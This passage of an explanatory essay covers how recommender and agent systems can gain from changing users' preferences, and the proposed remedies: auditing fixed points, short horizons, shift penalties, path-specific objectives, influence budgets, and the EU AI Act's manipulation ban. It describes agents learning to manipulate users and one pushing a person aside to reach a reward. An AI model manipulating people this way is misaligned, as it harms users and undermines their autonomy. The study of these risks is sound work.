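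The correlation may also be partly an artefact. The reported slope is −0.86 logits per logit, which suggests that susceptibility is the change in the fixed point from its baseline. If so, both variables include the baseline, and regression to the mean alone would produce a negative correlation. If the baseline and later fixed points were equally variable and unrelated, the correlation between the baseline and the change would still be −0.71. Measuring the baseline twice, with one measurement used as the predictor and the other used to calculate the change, would remove the part of the artefact caused by independent measurement errors.

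George and colleagues call their method the "first deployable auditing framework" for this kind of steering. An auditor would fit the small network to behaviour logs, calculate each user's fixed point after repeated misses, and flag any fixed points that drift outside a "natural reference distribution". So far, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the fixed point differs between ordinary and adversarial conditions in two laboratory tasks.

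Those tasks have two possible responses and a clear outcome after each. In *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024) had already noted that studies using such networks mostly relied on simple tasks like these. A video app offers thousands of options, and its logs don't show whether the viewer found a video rewarding. An auditor would have to pick a substitute measure, such as whether the viewer finished the video, and the fixed point would depend on that choice.

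Finding a reference group is harder still. Laboratory researchers can compare steered players with others whose rewards weren't designed to steer them, but every log on a platform comes from someone whose options the algorithm has already selected. If the algorithm steers everyone in the same direction, their fixed points will move together and nobody will look unusual. Using each user's earlier records as the reference doesn't solve this, because the algorithm was operating then too. A fixed point can also move for reasons unrelated to steering, such as a favourite channel improving.

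False alarms would be common even with a perfect reference group. Suppose a platform steers 10,000 of its million users, and the auditor flags anyone outside the range that contains 95% of unsteered people. If the test catches all of the 64% of steered users who don't resist, it will correctly flag 6,400 people. It will also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 unsteered users, so only about one flag in nine will be right. The method might still detect a shift in the average of a large group, but it wouldn't identify which members were steered.

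A browser extension could supply part of the missing reference by showing some volunteers their options in random order. Researchers could also test the method on new players before relying on it, without telling the auditor who received which rewards. Some players would get random schedules, some would face a learned agent, and others would face RaCaS, the hand-written program that steered people about as strongly as the learned agent. Another group would get a schedule in which one option really improved, to check whether the method misclassifies ordinary learning as manipulation.

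## Training agents so that changing people is not rewarded

Besides measuring influence after it has happened, designers can change the training objective so that the agent gains less from changing people. They can shorten the horizon, penalize the agent for the changes it causes, calculate its reward as if the person had not changed, or cap the amount of change. All of these except shortening the horizon require an estimate of how the person would have developed otherwise.

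### Shorter horizons

An agent that maximises only today's reward has no incentive to change people so that it earns more reward tomorrow. In the two-step example, the agent showed item Y to raise later clicks only when γ was above 0.5. With long horizons, the incentive to influence people becomes hard to avoid. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simple model in which a person can switch once, permanently, to new preferences. If the switch raises the average reward per step, an agent that maximises total reward has an influence incentive once its horizon is long enough. For example, even if the first showing of Y lost 5 clicks instead of 0.1, a gain of 0.2 clicks a day would make up the loss in 25 days.

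A short horizon also removes benefits that take time. Suppose X is an easy exercise, Y is a harder one, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. A pupil gets X right 60% of the time, and gets Y right 50% of the time at first and 80% after practice. A tutor trained to maximize only the next reward would never set Y. The short horizon prevents both this teaching and the manipulation because the rewards are the same in the two cases. It also doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait.

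Repeated retraining can bring the incentive back. Suppose a company runs two one-step recommenders on separate groups of users for four weeks. The one that favours X averages a click rate of 0.6. The other happens to favour Y, and its click rate is 0.5 in the first week and 0.8 in the next three, an average of 0.725. The company keeps the second recommender, which changed its users, although both were trained only for immediate clicks. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that cycles of retraining and tuning may favour long-term manipulation in this way, even in systems that learn only to predict short-term outcomes.

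Krueger and colleagues also found that population-based training partly restored a longer horizon in a pure prediction task. A learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed the random variation in the other at the next step. That prediction added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and reduced the error at the next. Learners almost never made this sacrifice under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training with a large population.

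The researchers tried to prevent this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the learner that made the change. Swapping mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated news site. In the cooperation game, one of the simple tests, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when ten learners faced selection after every step.

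### Charging for preference shifts

A penalty lets designers keep a long horizon while discouraging the agent from changing the person. In the two-step example at γ = 1, suppose the agent's score falls by L for each unit by which it raises the user's click rate on Y. Showing Y twice yields 1.3 clicks and raises the rate by 0.3, for a score of 1.3 − 0.3L. Showing X twice yields 1.2 clicks and doesn't change the rate, so the agent goes back to showing X once L exceeds one third.

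The total penalty has to grow with the length of the interaction. Over ten days, showing Y every day gets 7.7 clicks and showing X every day gets 6, so a one-time penalty would work only if L exceeded about 5.7. If the penalty instead applies every day that the click rate remains shifted, an L of two thirds is enough however long the interaction lasts.

Designers of a real system don't know that the shift is 0.3. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, estimate it from records of what a recommender offered and what users chose. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item's features as another list, x. The item's value to the user is u·x, the sum of the products of matching numbers. They assume that people tend to choose items they value more:

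P(choose x) ∝ P(x is on offer) × exp(β u·x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how consistently people choose the items they value. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability for each possible set of preferences u at the next step. The researchers can't observe u directly, so they train the network to find preferences that would have made the user's actual next choice likely.

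To forecast the effect of a new policy, they let it offer items to the model, which simulates a choice. They then add the items and the choice to the history and repeat. Many such simulations show how preferences would probably change under a policy that nobody has yet used on people.

The forecast then needs a baseline for comparison. One candidate is the user's initial preferences, though using them means treating every change as suspect. The other is how preferences would develop if a recommender chose items at random, which the researchers use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Their penalised agent scores each item under the preferences it predicts its own policy would produce, the initial preferences, and the preferences expected under random recommendations, and it maximises the sum. An item with scores of 5, −4 and −3 totals −2, so the agent would prefer an item that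 scores 2 on all three, for a total of 6.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable when they held certain preferences. An agent could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table gives total scores per simulated user, always calculated with the users' true preferences.

| How the agent trained | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-recommender preferences | Sum |
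|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known user dynamics, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Known user dynamics, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Learned user model, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Learned user model, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, and it worked almost as well when the agent trained on the learned model. It also reduced engagement by about 30% with known dynamics and 14% with learned ones, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes. An unpenalised agent with a horizon of one step scored 9.69 in total, so a short horizon helped, but less than the penalty did.

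The penalised agents were trained to maximise the sum, so its rise is not evidence that users were better off. The learned model was also least reliable for the unpenalised agent trained on it, which is where a designer would need it most. It estimated that agent's total at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised agent was close, at 15.15 compared with a true 15.52, and it still ranked the two agents correctly.

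Real people may be harder to model. In the simulation, the researchers had the correct rule for how preferences produce choices, but designers of a real system would have to guess it. When the researchers deliberately used a wrong rule, the model predicted choices less well, so designers could check real data for poor predictions, which may mean their rule is wrong. To check the preferences themselves, they would need tests like the repeated choices described earlier.

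The main objection to a penalty is that its baseline is hard to choose. If the baseline is people's initial preferences, the penalty applies to teaching someone to enjoy science lectures just as it does to leading them to gambling videos. Using the preferences people would have had without the recommender avoids some of this, but people might become more polarised without it too. Designers also have to decide what "without the recommender" means. It could mean random items, newest items first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

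### Calculating reward as if the person had not changed

Designers can also withhold credit for a change instead of penalizing it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for what they call delicate state. Delicate state is any part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, for which designers can't easily specify a good reward and which an agent could harm through deliberate manipulation.

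The method starts from a causal diagram like the one described earlier, in which today's item affects the user's taste, which affects tomorrow's click. The designer cuts the arrow from today's item to tomorrow's taste but keeps the direct arrows from each day's item to that day's click. The designer then calculates the reward using the taste the user would have had if the agent had taken a default action.

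Suppose the default action is to show X, after which the user would click Y with probability 0.5 tomorrow. Showing Y twice then scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, although a real user would click 1.3 times on average. Showing X twice scores 1.2, so the agent shows X without the designer having to set a penalty.

This objective removes the benefit of changing the person but doesn't reward the agent for keeping the person the same. If a friend gets the user interested in Y, the agent can respond by showing Y. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point by a long one. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river and take the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long path. But if one of its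 occasional random actions knocks the person into the river, the agent takes the short path.

Designers can estimate the unchanged state by simulating a trusted policy, by applying a rule for how the state usually develops, or by assuming it stays at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the action the agent is choosing, or the incentive to change people returns.

The researchers tested all three approaches in the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. Across 100 runs, each approach slowed the change in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Changes in loyalty stayed about the same, as intended. Context swapping reduced the change in interests at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommender more accurate.

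Interests still changed under every approach, and even under random recommendations, because the simulation builds in that shift. Path-specific objectives remove the agent's incentive to change people, but they don't stop it from changing them as a side effect. If the articles that best match someone's current views also radicalise them, an agent may recommend those articles just to get an immediate click. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter influences in many directions, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

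The causal model must also include every route by which a changed taste can raise the reward. Suppose a changed taste makes a user return more often, but the designer has left out the arrow from taste to return visits. The agent will then get credit for those visits, which gives it an incentive to change the taste.

The model must also predict how an unchanged person would respond. If it estimates the unchanged user's click rate on Y at more than 0.7 instead of 0.5, showing Y twice scores more than 1.2 and the agent chooses Y again. An experiment can show how people click after seeing Y, but not how they would have clicked if seeing Y hadn't changed their taste. Beyond a single step, designers can't determine the path-specific effect from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They also need some way to observe the delicate state.

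### Influence budgets

Under a penalty, an agent can still cause a large change if the reward is large enough to cover the charge. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose fixed limits that no reward can outweigh. They compare a person's expected preferences θₜ at step t under the agent's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

d measures the distance between the two. A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over all steps is at most a budget B and Δ(t) never exceeds a cap δ.

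Suppose the agent from the two-step example runs for seven days with B = 1 and δ = 0.4. Each day with a shifted click rate uses 0.3 of the budget, so the budget allows three such days. The agent's best policy is to show X for three days, switch to Y on the fourth, and collect the extra clicks on the last three. This earns 4.7 clicks, compared with 4.2 for showing X throughout. The user's changed taste may last for months, but the budget covers only the seven days. To include the later effects, designers would have to keep counting shifts after the agent's horizon ends.

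Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast people change, but their formula limits how far a person can be from the baseline at any time. It allows a sudden jump of 0.4 but forbids a gradual shift of 0.5 over a year. If a company averaged preferences across its users, opposite changes could also cancel out, as they can in a randomised test.

An advantage of the proposal is that designers can choose a baseline that suits the system's purpose. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the agent with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. The agent could then change a pupil as much as a good tutor would, and none of that change would count against its budget. The paper reports no experiments and leaves others to choose the budget, cap, distance measure and baseline.

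### Which preferences should judge a change?

A tutor and a seducer may change what a person wants by the same amount. Measuring distance from a baseline doesn't distinguish them, so someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. One approach is to ask whether the person approves, but their answer may depend on when they are asked.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one recommended to him at −100. That recommendation turns him into an enthusiast, and he rates each later one at +100. The table shows five of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

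| Preferences that judge the outcome | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | With three or more recommendations, converting Bob earns more than leaving Bob alone |
| Those the person has at the end | Bob the enthusiast approves of everything, so even one recommendation pays |
| Those the person has at the start | If Bob starts as an enthusiast, the agent keeps Bob one, even if Bob later objects |
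| Those the person would have had without the system | The agent can't help the person develop better preferences than those |
| All those the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

The remaining objectives cover only the next step, rule out any departure from how preferences would naturally develop, or use a single set of preferences that the designer considers correct. Retraining the agent on Bob's latest preferences would not help, because Bob, now an enthusiast, would ask it to keep doing the same thing.

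An assistant can have an incentive to influence people even when the standard for judging its success is fixed in advance. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although being one would not make Derek happy. An assistant that judges success by this initial ambition will encourage Derek to become a poet and then to remain one, however much Derek comes to dislike it. It will do the same if it judges success by the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant. The random-recommender penalty and path-specific objectives rely on similar standards.

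Requiring agreement from every version of the person protects Bob and Derek but can rule out teaching. A pupil who hates fractions may rate a month of lessons as worse than none, even if they would later be glad of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make a contested judgement about which influence is legitimate.

One practical compromise is to ask people about a change both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval at both times would be better evidence than approval afterwards alone. But a platform that profits from extra use has a reason to ignore the first answer, and some requests would be unethical to follow.

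### Four criteria for manipulation

The 2023 paper also examines four features that people commonly use to distinguish manipulation from other influence. Each is useful, but none is enough to determine whether an influence is manipulative.

An incentive to change people does not by itself make a system manipulative. An agent that chooses maths exercises to improve learning needs an incentive to change what pupils believe. A system can also manipulate people without being rewarded for it, for example by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

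Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how to affect an objective, whether or not the system is conscious. This distinguishes a systematic tactic from a random action that happened to mislead someone. Researchers could look for intent by changing the consequences of a tactic. If an agent shows people certain content only when doing so will raise later clicks, its behaviour looks like a plan. However, researchers have not agreed on a test, and some proposed definitions require access to the system's internal model of the world, which may be hard to find.

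Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who understands an attempt to influence them has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Covertness separates a tutor whose pupil has asked to learn from a seducer who hides their aims. But almost nobody understands a recommender completely, so the criterion has to specify what people need to know. Asking people whether a system influenced them may also prompt them to say yes.

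To judge whether something is harmful, we have to compare it with what would otherwise have happened and decide which outcome is better. Some apparent manipulation may do good. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some people would still call this harmful because it bypasses deliberation.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

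The European Union's AI Act combines these criteria in Article 5(1)(a), which bans certain manipulative systems only if several conditions all hold. The right-hand column gives examples of relevant evidence, which the Act does not prescribe.

| What the ban requires | Evidence that could help show it |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Records of its messages and of what users could notice |
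| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Design documents, or tests of what users understood |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | A randomised comparison with a stated alternative |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Financial losses, injuries or other outcomes |

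The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the law and the European Commission's guidelines, explains that the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. Before the Act's text was final, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that "purposefully" be read in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. Their definition of intent would exclude accidents but include a systematic pattern that an agent learned without its designers' knowledge.

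*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers other ways to attribute intent to a chatbot, such as by its designers' aims or the product's purpose. It also suggests asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in a negligence case. A company that rewarded clicks over a long horizon might struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a resulting change in its users, given the simulations researchers have published since 2020.

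The ban covers effects as well as objectives, so a company could not rely only on removing the influence incentive. A path-specific agent might still distort people's decisions as a side effect. But neither an incentive nor a preference shift breaches the ban on its own. In the two-step example, a rise in the click rate from 0.5 to 0.8 would show influence, but it would not show deception, an impaired decision or significant harm.

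The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published its guidelines two days later. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding and each case needs its own assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an independent guide, the amendment adds two prohibitions from December 2026, bringing the total to ten.

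Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Consent does not make a prohibited practice lawful, but a pupil's consent to a tutoring system could still count as evidence that the system hid nothing and left the pupil able to make an informed decision.
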